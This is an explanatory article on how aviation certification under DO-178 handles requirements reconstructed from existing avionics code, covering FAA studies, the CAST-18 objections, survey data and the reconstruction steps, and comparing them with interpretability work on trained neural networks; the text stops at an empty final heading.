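# Reverse engineering of legacy avionics software in certification, and what it offers as a precedent for neural network interpretability

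## Background: certified avionics software, legacy code and trained networks

Avionics software is the software in an aircraft's electronic equipment, such as flight controls, engine controllers and cockpit displays. Before a new airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must satisfy an aviation authority, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that this software is fit for its job. Companies usually do that by writing requirements, then a design, then code, then tests, and recording which item came from which. Sometimes the code already exists and may have run well for years, but its requirements were lost or never written down. A company that wants to use the code in an aircraft then has to reconstruct the requirements from the code itself.

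Aviation engineers call this reverse engineering. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a study for the FAA, defines it as using information from a description of the software that is closer to the machine to produce a more abstract one, typically requirements from source code. The definition depends on where the information comes from, not on which description was written first, so an engineer who writes requirements for existing code without looking at that code is not reverse engineering.

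Researchers who study artificial neural networks also use "reverse engineering" for attempts to find out how a finished network arrives at its outputs. Aviation authorities have accepted reconstructed requirements as evidence, subject to conditions. Whether a reconstructed account of a network could ever have the same standing depends a good deal on what the aviation records are for.

### DO-178 and the software levels

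The document behind the practice is DO-178, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12. The first edition appeared in 1982 and was revised in 1985. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, appeared in December 1992, and DO-178C in December 2011. The committee for DO-178C was instructed to keep it compatible with DO-178B wherever possible (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018), and the result was an update with a set of supplements on newer techniques. Romanski and colleagues wrote about DO-178B but expected their findings to hold for DO-178C.

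The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents DO-178 as an acceptable means, but not the only one, of complying with the airworthiness regulations. Applicants are not legally required to use DO-178 and may propose another means, but those who choose it must follow it in every respect that applies.

The standard consists mainly of objectives, which are conditions that must hold by the end, for example that the high-level requirements comply with the system's requirements. It also lists suggested activities for meeting the objectives and describes the evidence needed to show they have been met. This evidence, called life cycle data, consists of plans, requirements, design, code, tests, review records and the links between them. Holloway and Graydon note that an applicant may substitute other activities if the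 authority agrees. An applicant can start from the code only because the standard prescribes no order of work.

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which is a letter. Engineers responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft system assign it in a separate process, based on how bad the result could be if the software misbehaved.

| Level | Worst effect of misbehaviour | What the applicant must show, on top of the level below |
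|---|---|---|
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements that satisfy the system's requirements, a program that meets them, control of versions, quality assurance |
| C | Major | Low-level requirements, a software architecture, source code that agrees with both |
| B | Hazardous | Closer checks of fit with the target computer, and independent reviewers for many of the checks |
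| A | Catastrophic | More independence still, and the strictest checks on how thorough the tests were |

The step from level D to level C matters most for reconstruction, because from level C upwards the applicant has to account for the program's internal workings. At level D the program is close to a black box. One person states what it must do, and another tests whether it does. Under the FAA circular, the design description and source code are not part of the type design data (the body of data that defines the approved product) at level D.

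### One requirement on its way down

The chain starts with a system requirement, which concerns the equipment as a whole and may not mention software. Engineers use it to derive high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do. They then write low-level requirements that are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from without further information. The programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions the machine runs. Engineers write the tests from the requirements. They also record links in both directions along the whole chain, which the industry calls traceability.

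Romanski and colleagues give the example of thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing and can be deadly in flight. Under System Requirement 25, the system must inhibit reverse thrust when there is no weight on the wheels, meaning the aircraft is not on the ground. The matching high-level requirement, HR1.7, is that the software must set a discrete (a two-state output) named REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when bit 7 at memory address 2F33 is zero.

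Both look perfectly definite. Yet a software engineer who has only the system requirement cannot get to HR1.7 without answers to a list of questions:

- What physically represents REVERSE THRUST? Is it a voltage on a pin?
- Does a high voltage mean TRUE or FALSE?
- Does TRUE mean that reverse thrust is inhibited?
- Does weight on wheels arrive as a bit that the software can read straight from memory?
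- Does a zero in that bit mean that there is weight on the wheels?
- How soon after the wheels touch down does the bit change?
- Can the signal bounce, flickering between its two values?

Two of these are enough to reverse the meaning of HR1.7. If TRUE means inhibited and zero means no weight on the wheels, HR1.7 agrees with the system requirement. It also agrees if TRUE means available and zero means weight on the wheels, provided the software sets FALSE the rest of the time. In the other two combinations, the software blocks the reversers on the runway and allows them in the air. The code and the wording of HR1.7 are identical in all four cases, so an engineer who started from the code could write HR1.7 accurately without knowing which case applies to the aircraft.

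The study does not take the example to lower levels, but the remaining steps are easy to sketch. A low-level requirement would name the function that reads the address, how often it runs and how it isolates bit 7. The source code would be a line or two. One test would set the bit to zero and check that the output is TRUE. A second test would set it to one, and the tester would then find that HR1.7 contains no expected result for that case.

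Suppose the programmers decide to ignore any change in the bit that lasts less than a fifth of a second, so that a bouncy landing does not switch the reversers on and off. Nothing in System Requirement 25 corresponds to that delay, so it is a derived requirement, one that does not trace to a higher-level requirement. The software team has to pass it to the people assessing system safety. The delay may concern them because it also keeps the reversers available for a fifth of a second after the aircraft bounces back into the air.

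### Why the linked records count as evidence

DO-178 contains very little explanation of why linked documents should persuade anyone that software is safe. Holloway and Graydon, both at NASA, tried to supply that explanation for the FAA by writing out DO-178C's implicit argument as an assurance case, a structured argument in which claims rest on evidence and each step has a stated reason, or warrant. They kept to the text and avoided guessing, and the FAA's former chief scientist for software was among those who checked their drafts. They do not claim that theirs is the only case the standard supports.

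The top claim at level D is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support it. The first is that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements that apply to software. The evidence is reviewers' confirmation that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and trace to them. The second is that the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements, and the evidence for this is mostly testing.

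Neither claim is enough alone. A program that implements HR1.7 exactly will pass every test written from HR1.7, whichever of the four readings above is used. Only a comparison with System Requirement 25 shows that two of those readings are wrong.

Holloway and Graydon point out a gap in this argument. Both supporting claims are about correctness, but the conclusion is about safety, and correct software can still be dangerous. They argue that the step from correctness to safety is legitimate in aviation only because a separate safety process has already put whatever safety needs into the system requirements, and because every derived requirement is passed to that same process. A team can follow DO-178C faithfully and correctly implement bad system requirements. Holloway and Graydon add that DO-178C alone would work poorly in fields where software developers usually write their own requirements.

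Holloway and Graydon first put low-level requirements in the main argument of their level C case, then moved them to what they call the confidence argument, which concerns how far to trust the evidence for the main claims. Several DO-178C experts agreed with the move. On this interpretation, low-level requirements serve mainly to give grounds for trusting that the program meets its high-level requirements, at software levels where a mistake would do more harm. This matters for reconstructed designs, because a low-level requirement written after the code cannot have guided the programmer, but it might still add confidence if writing or reviewing it reveals faults that the tests missed.

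The NASA case also has gaps, which Holloway and Graydon attribute to the standard. In every confidence argument in the case, they assume that the records are complete, but no objective requires the applicant to show directly that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. For most objectives, they could find no stated reason why meeting them should be sufficient, so in their warrants they often simply assert that it is. The committee that revised the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members mostly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which objectives belonged at which level. In a way, Holloway and Graydon were reverse engineering the standard, working back from the finished text to the thinking behind it, and they had the most difficulty recovering the reasons for its objectives.

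People in the industry had doubts much earlier. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports on two workshops in 1998 at which participants raised more than 200 concerns about DO-178B and the approval process. Some said it was unclear how effective certain required activities were, or how much the standard added to other accepted practice. The workshops were not a representative sample, as Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge, and companies that pay for the paperwork have a motive to doubt it. Still, these concerns fit the results of the NASA reconstruction two decades later. It found that the records have a sensible argument behind them, but that the standard doesn't specify how much each piece contributes.

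### How software comes to lack its records

Software can lack life cycle data for reasons other than age. Open-source code is a common example. Its licence gives everybody the source, but the code usually comes without requirements, design records or test evidence. Commercial components can have the same gap, since a vendor who never planned to sell to aircraft makers had no reason to produce the data.

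Code that needs these records can also come from the compiler. Compilers come with a run-time library that implements language features such as memory allocation and mathematical functions. If the avionics program uses those features, the library becomes part of the airborne software, and somebody has to produce the same records for it as for the rest. Some compilers insert equivalent code directly into the program, and the applicant has to verify that code as well. The FAA study includes the run-time library of GNAT, an open-source compiler for the language Ada. The company Verocel reconstructed the life cycle data for this library, and the FAA accepted the library for use on the Boeing 787 at levels up to A.

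Other cases are older programs that a company has translated into another language to run on modern hardware, programs from earlier projects that were sparsely documented from the start, and prototypes. When a team develops a prototype's code, requirements and design together in quick iterations, without baselines (identified versions, frozen except for controlled changes), it can finish with a working program and documents that describe an earlier version.

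In July 2010 Romanski and colleagues surveyed people who work with DO-178B, and 162 answered the software questions. Among those who had used reverse engineering on projects submitted for approval, about half had applied it to commercial off-the-shelf products. Between two thirds and four fifths had used it to fill gaps in the records of new or adapted projects, and 83% had worked iteratively, coding from draft requirements and refining both. Reverse engineering therefore looks like a fairly ordinary part of the job, and much of it seems to involve recent code. The percentages are weak evidence, because respondents were self-selected and the invitations went to lists with nearly 4,000 entries (some people were on several).

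In its circular, the FAA uses "legacy software" for software that it approved under an earlier edition of DO-178. Such software may have every record that its edition required. "Previously developed software" is broader, covering anything that existed before the current project began, approved or not. DO-178B explicitly permits reverse engineering to regenerate missing life cycle data, but in 2003 a group of certification authorities raised concerns about the practice in a position paper, CAST-18.

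### Trained networks and mechanistic interpretability

A neural network is also a program. Its designer chooses its architecture, which specifies how many layers it has, how many units are in each layer, and which units feed into which others. A typical unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the answer on. A small network has thousands of weights and a large language model has billions or more. The architecture fixes the arithmetic the network performs, but what that arithmetic accomplishes depends on the weights, so two networks with the same architecture may do entirely different jobs.

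Training a neural network starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, computes a score for how wrong the outputs are, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. People document the task, the data, the training procedure and the test results. They may well also write something like a high-level requirement, for instance that the network must find the runway in a camera image from a given distance. But there are no low-level requirements, because no engineer set the individual weights from a written statement of what each should do. For most legacy code, somebody once knew what each line was for and that knowledge has been lost, whereas nobody had that knowledge when a network's weights were set.

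Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They look for features, which are units or directions in the network's internal values that stand for something identifiable, such as a curved edge in a picture. They also look for circuits, which are connected sets of features or components that together carry out a task. They can test an explanation by altering or disabling the parts it names and checking whether the output changes as expected. They call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. A description of a circuit is more detailed than "it finds runways" but more abstract than the weights from which researchers derive it. Deriving it is therefore reverse engineering under the FAA study's definition, and the description is at about the same level of abstraction as a low-level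 requirement.

Certification authorities have accepted designs reconstructed from legacy avionics code as evidence often enough that we can examine the conditions they imposed. For neural networks, the harder part may be deciding which of those conditions depended on a programmer having written the code.

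## What certification authorities demanded of applicants who worked backwards from code

Section 12.1.4 of DO-178, part of its guidance on previously developed software, covers upgrading a development baseline, which means bringing the records of existing software up to what its new use requires. Suppose the FAA approved a supplier's display software at level D, and an aircraft maker now wants it for a level C function. The supplier didn't have to write low-level requirements at level D, so there may not be any. Item d of section 12.1.4 lets the supplier use reverse engineering to regenerate life cycle data that is "inadequate or missing".

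DO-178B defined reverse engineering as "the method of extracting software design information from the source code" (Rierson and Lingberg, 2003, *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*). DO-178C has a wider definition, "the process of developing higher level software data from existing software data", which also covers deriving high-level requirements from low-level ones.

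### The conflict with section 5.2.1a

Under section 5.2.1a of DO-178B, the architecture and low-level requirements "are developed from the high-level requirements". An applicant who wrote the low-level requirements from source code has not done that, and Romanski and colleagues conclude that nobody who uses reverse engineering can comply with 5.2.1a as worded. The table of objectives at the back of the standard has a shorter version, "Low-level requirements are developed", which reconstructed requirements could satisfy.

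They found no such conflict elsewhere in the standard. Section 3 prescribes no particular life cycle, although its illustrations all run from requirements to code, and section 4, on planning, favours neither direction. Section 6, on verification, requires the low-level requirements to comply with the high-level ones, which a reviewer can check whichever set came first. An applicant could therefore pass every check on the finished documents and still fail 5.2.1a because of the order in which they were written.

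Most readers would probably let the specific permission in 12.1.4 override the general wording of 5.2.1a. Authorities evidently did, since they approved reverse engineering projects. But a certifier who distrusted the method could still cite 5.2.1a, and Romanski and colleagues wanted the authorities to publish guidance modifying that wording.

### Software that already has an approval

In its 2017 circular, AC 20-115D, the FAA gives a procedure for legacy software. The applicant first reviews the software's service record and addresses any safety problems found in it, then compares the level at which an authority approved the software with the level the new use requires. The 1982 edition of DO-178 had three categories (critical, essential and non-essential) and the 1985 revision had levels 1 to 3, so the circular includes a table for converting them to the current lettered levels. Software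 at level 2 under the 1985 revision is acceptable for levels B, C and D, but not for A.

If the old level is high enough and the applicant changes nothing, the original approval can stand and the applicant doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Even software from the 1980s can fly in a new aircraft with its original paperwork, provided its job is no more critical than before. If the old level is too low, the applicant must upgrade the baseline, including the processes and procedures, under section 12.1.4.

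Item d concerns existing software with inadequate records, but developers were also working backwards on new projects. In its announcement of the FAA research contract that led to the 2016 study, Verocel (2009) gave two examples of reverse engineering: writing source code before the requirements, and formalising a design after the code is complete. Mike DeWalt, of the partner firm CSI, said in the announcement that the practice was widespread and that people misunderstood the guidance and applied it inconsistently. His firm had an interest in saying so, because it had just won a contract to clear up the confusion, but the survey that followed gives him some support.

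### What CAST-18 objected to

The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST) was an international group of regulators' representatives. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page, it first met in November 1990 to give the authorities' view of the draft DO-178B, and later published recommendations as position papers. By 2003 a number of applicants had proposed reverse engineering, each with a different process. That June, CAST set out its concerns in position paper 18.

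In their conference paper, presented four months later, Rierson and Lingberg objected that some developers treated reverse engineering as a way to generate the required documents "without intent to build in quality". They thought the work also had to give assurance that the data was correct, that people understood what the software did, and that the software did what the system required of it. (Barbara Lingberg was later on the FAA team that reviewed the 2016 study.)

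The FAA no longer hosts CAST-18. Romanski and colleagues restate its concerns in an appendix, in their own words but with CAST-18's section numbers, and answer each one. Romanski was president of Verocel, a company that reconstructs certification records, so he had a commercial interest in the answers.

Much of CAST's concern was about applicants who did not disclose reverse engineering. A company's plans might describe only the usual requirements-first process when its engineers in fact started from the code. An applicant's main planning document, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, explains at the outset how the applicant will meet the standard. At the end, the applicant submits a Software Accomplishment Summary. If only the summary mentions reverse engineering, the authority learns of it after the work is done. CAST worried that late involvement by the authority leads to significant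 rework, which introduces further errors, especially where the requirements, design and trace records are poor to begin with. An earlier FAA order provided for reviews at the planning, development, verification and final certification stages, so a certifier who is not told at the planning review may discover the practice halfway through a project.

This complaint has a technical basis. A low-level requirement that guided a programmer can look identical to one that an engineer wrote afterwards from the code. Unless the company identified and tracked the versions of each document, a reviewer cannot tell which came first. Romanski and colleagues propose that, unless someone can show that no information flowed backwards from code to requirements, certifiers should assume that some did.

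CAST also saw no justification for believing that the method worked, and thought it weakened the claims an applicant could make about the software's integrity. Romanski and colleagues argue that past projects have demonstrated the method's viability, citing their survey, in which 63 of 162 respondents had worked on a project that used reverse engineering and only one such project failed to gain approval. This argument is weak because approval shows only that a certifier was satisfied, and CAST was asking whether certifiers should be. The study's better evidence is the contractor's record of defects that its engineers found while reconstructing requirements. Romanski and colleagues concede more on integrity, acknowledging that universities teach reverse engineering far less than ordinary development, and that engineers may trust code because it already runs and so investigate it less thoroughly.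 They recommend training, mentoring and closer oversight.

Another concern was that some applicants proposed to reconstruct records for software that was still changing, had no acceptable documented service history and came from a process less strict than DO-178B. Romanski and colleagues reply that verification should demonstrate integrity, whatever the product's past. They add that instability soon becomes obvious, because every change to the code forces engineers to redo the requirements, and costs become unmanageable. In that case they would stop the reconstruction and debug the code informally first. This is sensible advice, but it relies on rising costs to reveal the problem and gives the certifier no criterion for refusing.

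CAST also feared that nobody on a project might know what the code was for. To address this, the study proposes requiring the applicant to name subject matter experts to the authority. About 60% of the developers surveyed had had access to such experts.

A further objection was that reconstructed requirements could follow the code too closely. An engineer may simply translate each line into English or pseudocode. The translation may describe the code accurately, but it does not state what the code is supposed to do, so a test written from it will pass even when the code does the wrong thing. Romanski and colleagues agree, and say that authorities should not permit the practice. They also warn that if the requirements are much more abstract than the code, two engineers working from the same code may write quite different ones, and a reviewer will struggle to confirm either. Nobody has a measure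 of how abstract the requirements should be, so the certifier has to judge.

The largest group of concerns, nearly all from section 4.5 of CAST-18, was about the links between documents:

- The reconstructed high-level requirements may not correspond to the requirements of the aircraft system. The thrust reverser requirement HR1.7, which is an accurate account of the code whether or not the code is safe, is the study's illustration of this.
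- The trace links may have gaps, which make it hard to tell whether a given function is there for a reason.
- The software may lack functions that the aircraft needs, and a description of the code will not reveal what the code leaves out.
- Engineers may fail to recognise derived requirements, because they do not know why a particular piece of code exists. Those requirements then never reach the people who assess system safety.

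Section 4.6 contains a similar worry about interfaces, the agreed forms in which one part of a system passes information to another. In an example from Romanski and colleagues, an interface allows a variable to be red or green, and programmers write code for both. Somebody later adds amber to the interface, but nobody updates the code. An engineer who reconstructs requirements from the code alone will cover only red and green. The omission can carry up to the high-level requirements, which may not be detailed enough for a reader to notice it. An engineer who also reads the interface specification will catch it.

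The study answers most of these concerns about links in much the same way, saying that the same faults can occur in ordinary development and that independent reviewers should find them. The first point is true, but the second depends on the reviewer having some source of information other than the code. In ordinary development, the reviewer compares the code with a requirement that existed before it. If the requirement came from the code, the comparison will find copying errors and little else, unless the reviewer can also consult an expert, a system requirement or an interface specification. CAST's concern about missing experts therefore affects nearly all the others.

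CAST's last concern was that information gets lost between companies when a project involves several of them, as reconstruction work often does. For the Ada run-time library on the Boeing 787, AdaCore maintained the code, Smiths Aerospace commissioned the records, Verocel produced them, and the library ran with an operating platform from Wind River Systems. The study recommends ordinary project management here: clear responsibilities, shared tracking of versions and faults, and enough expertise at each firm for its own part.

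### How certifiers behaved in practice

Romanski and colleagues also asked people how approval had gone. They use "certifier" for both the staff of certification authorities and designated engineering representatives, the engineers who approve data on the FAA's behalf. About 49 of the 162 respondents (roughly 30%) were certifiers. Respondents averaged 16 years of experience in software development.

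| Subject of the question | Developers | Certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Authorities initially rejected under 5% of projects | 18% reject any project that uses the method; certifiers turned down 16% of projects in all |
| Approval | Over 70% had their project approved | 53% would approve on the standard's objectives alone |
| Use of CAST-18 | Almost 20% used it or believed that the certifier did | Under 45% of those approving projects used it |

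The 18% and the 5% are hard to reconcile. If nearly one certifier in five refused every such project, developers should have met refusals more often. Romanski and colleagues assume that the projects got through later, after the applicants supplied more documents. That may be right, but the wording of the survey question could also explain the difference. A certifier who had turned down one bad proposal might well answer yes to "Do you reject any process that uses Reverse Engineering". The 18% is also only nine or so of about 49 people. The 16% figure is unreliable too, because one respondent claimed to have rejected 12 projects, an answer Romanski and colleagues discard as a probable typing error.

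The claim that only one project never gained approval has a bigger problem. The only matching number in the study's charts comes from a question about respondents' own experience with DO-178B work in general, where one person out of 70 had no approved projects to report. If that is the source of the claim, the "one project" is really one respondent, perhaps a newcomer, and we can't learn from the survey how many reverse-engineered projects failed for good.

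The 162 answers amount to a response rate of about 4% of the entries on the eight mailing lists, or somewhat more after allowing for overlap. One of the lists, with 380 entries, was Verocel's own. People whose business was reverse engineering had more reason to reply than people who had abandoned a project after an authority turned it down.

In the question that bore most directly on how good the method is, engineers compared the number of problems on projects with and without reverse engineering. Of the 47 who answered, 27 said it was about the same, 13 said there were more problems with reverse engineering and 7 said there were fewer. Romanski and colleagues admit that they worded the question badly, since respondents could take it to be about either the reconstruction process or the software, so the answers don't settle much.

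The survey indicates that certifiers normally approved projects but attached conditions. On 38% of projects the certifier asked for interpretations, constraints or data that DO-178B does not mention, and most of the approved projects had to change their plans. Romanski and colleagues find the 38% figure troubling because they think applicants should be able to rely on the text of the standard. But much of what CAST-18 calls for, such as named experts and a declared direction of work, is not among the standard's objectives, so a certifier who followed the paper had to ask for more. Developers disagreed about whether the FAA's written policy was sufficient, but they were mostly content with how the FAA handled their own approvals.

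### The study's advice on planning and disclosure

Since most of the friction came at the planning stage, several of the study's recommendations are about what an applicant should write down before the work begins:

- The plans should describe the direction in which information flows, for example from source code to low-level requirements, and should state the conditions for moving from one step to the next.
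- The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification should be "open and direct" about reverse engineering. If it isn't, the authority is likely to reject it, or there will be trouble when auditors uncover the extent of the practice.
- Engineers should put the lower layer, such as the source code, under version control before they start to write the upper layer.
- The company's standards for requirements and design should define how and when engineers may use the method.
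- Quality assurance staff should audit the work while it is going on and keep records, because information that flows backwards is harder to track.
- The plans should identify the experts and formalise their part.

A company whose existing plans cover only ordinary development can keep them and add a short reverse engineering plan that covers the steps that differ and refers to the old plans for the rest. If it has already done the work without such a plan, the study suggests repeating the work under one. *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014), a paper from the Turkish research institute TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, also makes planning the first stage of its method for third-party libraries and applications.

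Verocel's own practice was a little less direct than this advice. The plans for the Ada run-time library refer to "re-engineering" and never use the term "reverse engineering". But the plan for certification still acknowledged that re-engineered material might not match the original, and it committed Verocel and AdaCore staff to reviewing that material against the intent of the finished product.

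Romanski and colleagues validated their recommendations against this project and another Verocel project, on hardware. Both already had approval, so the validation shows that the recommendations fit what certifiers had accepted from one company. It cannot show that ignoring them would have made a project fail, or that following them would have produced better software.

### What guidance stands in 2026

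CAST-18 never had official force, as the FAA describes CAST's papers as neither policy nor guidance. CAST has been inactive since October 2016, and the authorities now work directly with industry on technical topics. According to the standards body RTCA, the Forum for Aeronautical Software writes topic papers on DO-178C and its companions. Those papers are for information only, as CAST's were, but the forum can bring the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, proposals for changing the standard.

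The FAA's instructions to its own certification staff have also become shorter. *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49A, 2018) dropped twelve chapters from the previous version. The FAA had moved some of their topics to two circulars, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69, and removed others. The remaining chapters cover software reviews, as well as inspections to confirm that the right version is in the aircraft. They do not cover reverse engineering.

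Reverse engineering can still affect how closely the FAA watches a project. The extent of review depends partly on whether the project uses novel methods or life cycles and whether it raises issues under section 12 of DO-178, which permits reverse engineering. The FAA's order includes an optional worksheet for scoring projects, and a low score means closer supervision. Heavy use of alternative methods or of section 12 can lower the score by up to 6 points out of a possible 212, while cooperation, openness and commitment of resources can raise it by up to 10, so an applicant could lose more points by hiding an unusual method than by using it.

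In Europe the equivalent of the circular is EASA's AMC 20-115D, which the FAA describes as harmonised with its own text as far as practicable. The FAA has also raised CAST-18's points in issue papers, each of which applies only to one project. The 2016 study is not FAA policy either, as its opening pages state. It called for a short job aid that certifiers could use directly, with reasons for each demand, so that different offices would treat the same proposal alike.

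DO-178C defines and permits reverse engineering, but an applicant in 2026 must still settle most of the conditions for using it with the certifier, much as applicants did when CAST wrote its paper.

### Which of these demands a network developer could meet now

Several of the demands concern how people conduct and record their work, and these would apply to a trained network with little change. For example, a team that wants to explain how a network finds runways in camera images could first write a plan that identifies the network, the behaviour it means to explain, the tools, the level of detail of the explanation and the result that would count as failure. Writing the plan first matters because a team that tries twenty explanations and reports the one that fits best ends up with much the same document as a team that predicted the result, just as a requirement written after the code looks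 like one written before it.

A network's weights are easy to freeze because they are a file of numbers, and a checksum (a short number computed from the whole file) will reveal any later change. Correcting a fault is harder. An engineer who finds a bad line of legacy code while reconstructing its requirements can raise a problem report, and a programmer can change that line without touching the rest. A network team would usually retrain, which can alter every weight, and its explanation would then describe the old network. CAST's concern about unstable products would therefore apply more strongly to networks, and it would be prudent to finish all training, including late adjustments, before the analysis begins.

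The team could also record where each part of its explanation came from. An analyst may have found an edge detector by studying the weights, or may have looked for one after noticing that the network fails when snow covers the runway markings. Both approaches are legitimate, but a reviewer needs to know which the analyst used, because only observations that played no part in forming the explanation can be used to check it independently. The team could also show the authority its plan at the start and have an outside auditor follow the work. None of this requires new science, but the team would have to decide to keep records.

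CAST's demand for a case that the method is viable would be harder for a network developer to meet. Romanski and colleagues could point to dozens of people who had worked on approved projects, but a network developer would have no such record. One substitute would be to run the method on test networks into which other researchers had built a known mechanism, and to report how often the analysts recovered it.

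## Reconstructing requirements from source code, step by step

Romanski and colleagues describe reconstruction as a cycle between two neighbouring descriptions of the same software, a more detailed lower layer and a more abstract upper layer. In their main example, the lower layer is the source code and the upper layer is the low-level requirements. Once engineers have finished that pair, they use the low-level requirements as the new lower layer and write high-level requirements from them.

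The cycle covers writing and reviewing the requirements and design. Engineers write the tests afterwards in the usual direction, from the finished requirements.

### Who does the work

The framework has seven roles. Most of them also exist in ordinary development, but some change when the work starts from code.

| Role | Duties | What changes when the work starts from code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter expert | Judges whether the product's behaviour is acceptable | The plans have to mention the role |
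| Requirements developer | Writes requirements and records the trace links | Works from the code, or from lower requirements |
| Architecture developer | Describes how the parts of the software fit together | Works from the code |
| Source code developer | Writes the code | May have written it with few or no requirements, or may rebuild it from object code |
| Verifier | Checks each document, and checks neighbouring layers against each other | Little |
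| Configuration manager | Identifies versions and controls changes | Freezes the documents in reverse order, code first |
| Quality assurer | Checks that people follow the plans | Nothing, provided that the plans describe the backward steps |

A team reconstructing requirements from source code can produce a full set without consulting anyone who knows what the equipment must do, so the study advises naming such experts in the plans. Plans for ordinary development don't need to name them, because someone with that knowledge supplies the first requirements. The role usually takes several people, and one may know autopilots or engines while another knows the code, perhaps from having written it. The code expert resolves inconsistencies that engineers find in the source, and the domain expert judges whether the resulting behaviour is what the aircraft needs.

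### Freezing the code and checking it alone

The first step is to baseline the source code by putting it under configuration management, so that anyone on the project can retrieve an exact copy of the version in use.

Without a baseline, an engineer might write a requirement from Monday's code and a reviewer might check it against Friday's. A change to one function can also affect its low-level requirements, the high-level requirements above them, the trace links, the review records and the tests. The study therefore advises teams to debug an unstable product first. Romanski and colleagues accept iterative development if the plans allow for it and the team knows what state each component is supposed to be in.

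A team can freeze one piece at a time, starting, for example, with a single source file from a mathematics library or a group of functions that manage one data structure. At the end, it collects the pieces under one baseline identifier for the certification package.

The team next writes a coding standard, a set of rules about how programmers may use the language. In ordinary development the standard exists before the code, but in reconstruction the team often has to write it afterward and then check how far the code departs from it. The code will probably violate some of the rules, because the original programmers never saw them. Romanski and colleagues still want the standard in place before anyone writes a requirement, so that the engineer who links requirements to code can also make a first check of each line against the standard.

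At this stage, a reviewer can already check the code against coding rules and check that its parts are consistent with each other, because neither check depends on the requirements. The team may do these checks informally now and repeat them formally later.

The framework has entry criteria, which are conditions that must hold before a step begins. For writing low-level requirements, they are roughly these:

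- The source code is under configuration control and meets at least a minimal coding standard.
- The company has approved and released the plans for the step, and the authority has approved the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification or held its planning review.
- The standards for requirements and code are themselves under configuration control.

### Writing the low-level requirements

An engineer now reads each function and writes down what it must do, recording links in both directions between the requirement and the lines of code. The engineer may also use other surviving material, such as specifications, user manuals or higher-level requirements. In the study's survey, 45% of the respondents who had used reverse engineering had tools that extract information from source code, such as which function calls which and where the program sets and uses each piece of data. These tools save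 a lot of tedious work, but they only extract facts about the code, and the engineer still has to work out its purpose.

Engineers are supposed to look for faults as they write the requirements. Romanski and colleagues give the example of a programmer who has combined two conditions with an arithmetic operator, such as a plus sign, instead of a logical one. The arithmetic version does not specify which condition the computer evaluates first. With the usual logical operators, the computer evaluates the first condition and skips the second if the first already determines the result, and a program may depend on that skip to avoid an illegal operation. The engineer should raise a problem report immediately, because the formal review of the code against its requirements cannot start until the team has frozen the requirements, which may be months away.

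Their other example involves a function that receives a pointer, which is the memory address of a value. A careful engineer will write a requirement that the function check the pointer before using it, and will report a problem here too if the code contains no such check. The engineer is therefore doing more than describing the code, because the requirement draws on what a competent programmer expects any function to do. The study also recommends making every such robustness check already in the code a low-level requirement, so that testers and reviewers will examine it.

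In the study's example, the step's exit criteria are that every part of the source code traces to a low-level requirement, every low-level requirement has been through a design review that includes the subject matter expert, and both layers are under configuration control. A team working function by function can declare one function "ready for review" before starting the next, but it can complete the requirement for the whole library only after every function has its own requirements. If the requirements are in a single document, the team must account for every change to it.

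Another of the study's examples shows a drawback of working piece by piece. A function called ALLOCATE hands out blocks of memory that are supposed to contain zeros. It could set each block to zero itself, or another part of the program could set all the memory to zero in advance and either forbid anyone to return a block or clear each block on its return. If the clearing happens elsewhere, ALLOCATE contains no code for it, so an engineer who reads only ALLOCATE can't tell whether another part of the program clears the memory or the programmer forgot to. The requirements for ALLOCATE could match its code perfectly and still omit that the blocks must contain zeros, which its callers rely on.

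### Reviews, problem reports and the next layer up

Reviewers first check the low-level requirements alone, for internal consistency and conformity with the company's requirements standard. Then, with both the requirements and the code frozen, they compare the two and look for anything missing, superfluous or wrong in the code. The study turns these into a three-part test for certification engineers.

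In ordinary development, a mismatch between requirements and code normally means that the programmer has to change the code. In reconstruction, the engineer may have misread correct code or correctly written down what faulty code should have done, so someone has to find out which before changing either.

They settle this in a problem report, which records the disagreement, how serious it is and how the team resolved it. Some reports turn out not to concern faults, because the engineer only wanted to confirm an assumption. Romanski and colleagues still want the team to keep these, with the name of the expert who answered, because together they record the discussion between the experts and the engineers. For a certifier checking whether an expert really took part, the questions and answers are better evidence than a signature on a checklist.

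The team then repeats the cycle one level up, writing high-level requirements from the low-level ones. Finally, the expert compares the high-level requirements with the system requirements. This comparison can begin only when the high-level requirements are under configuration control, the other checks on them are complete and no problem reports about them remain open. It ends when every high-level requirement traces to a review record. If the expert finds a software function that is missing from the system requirements but belongs there, the team raises a report against the system requirements.

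The study illustrates the expert's review with a function that calculates tangents. The tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches 90 degrees, so the engineer might ask how precise the answer has to be near there. The expert might notice that the requirement covers only one of the two kinds of "not a number" value, which computers use to mark invalid results, and that it is vague about extremely small numbers, which computers store in a special format. These points aren't obvious to someone who only knows what a tangent is, so the expert also has to know how computers do arithmetic.

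### Why the input cannot be assumed correct

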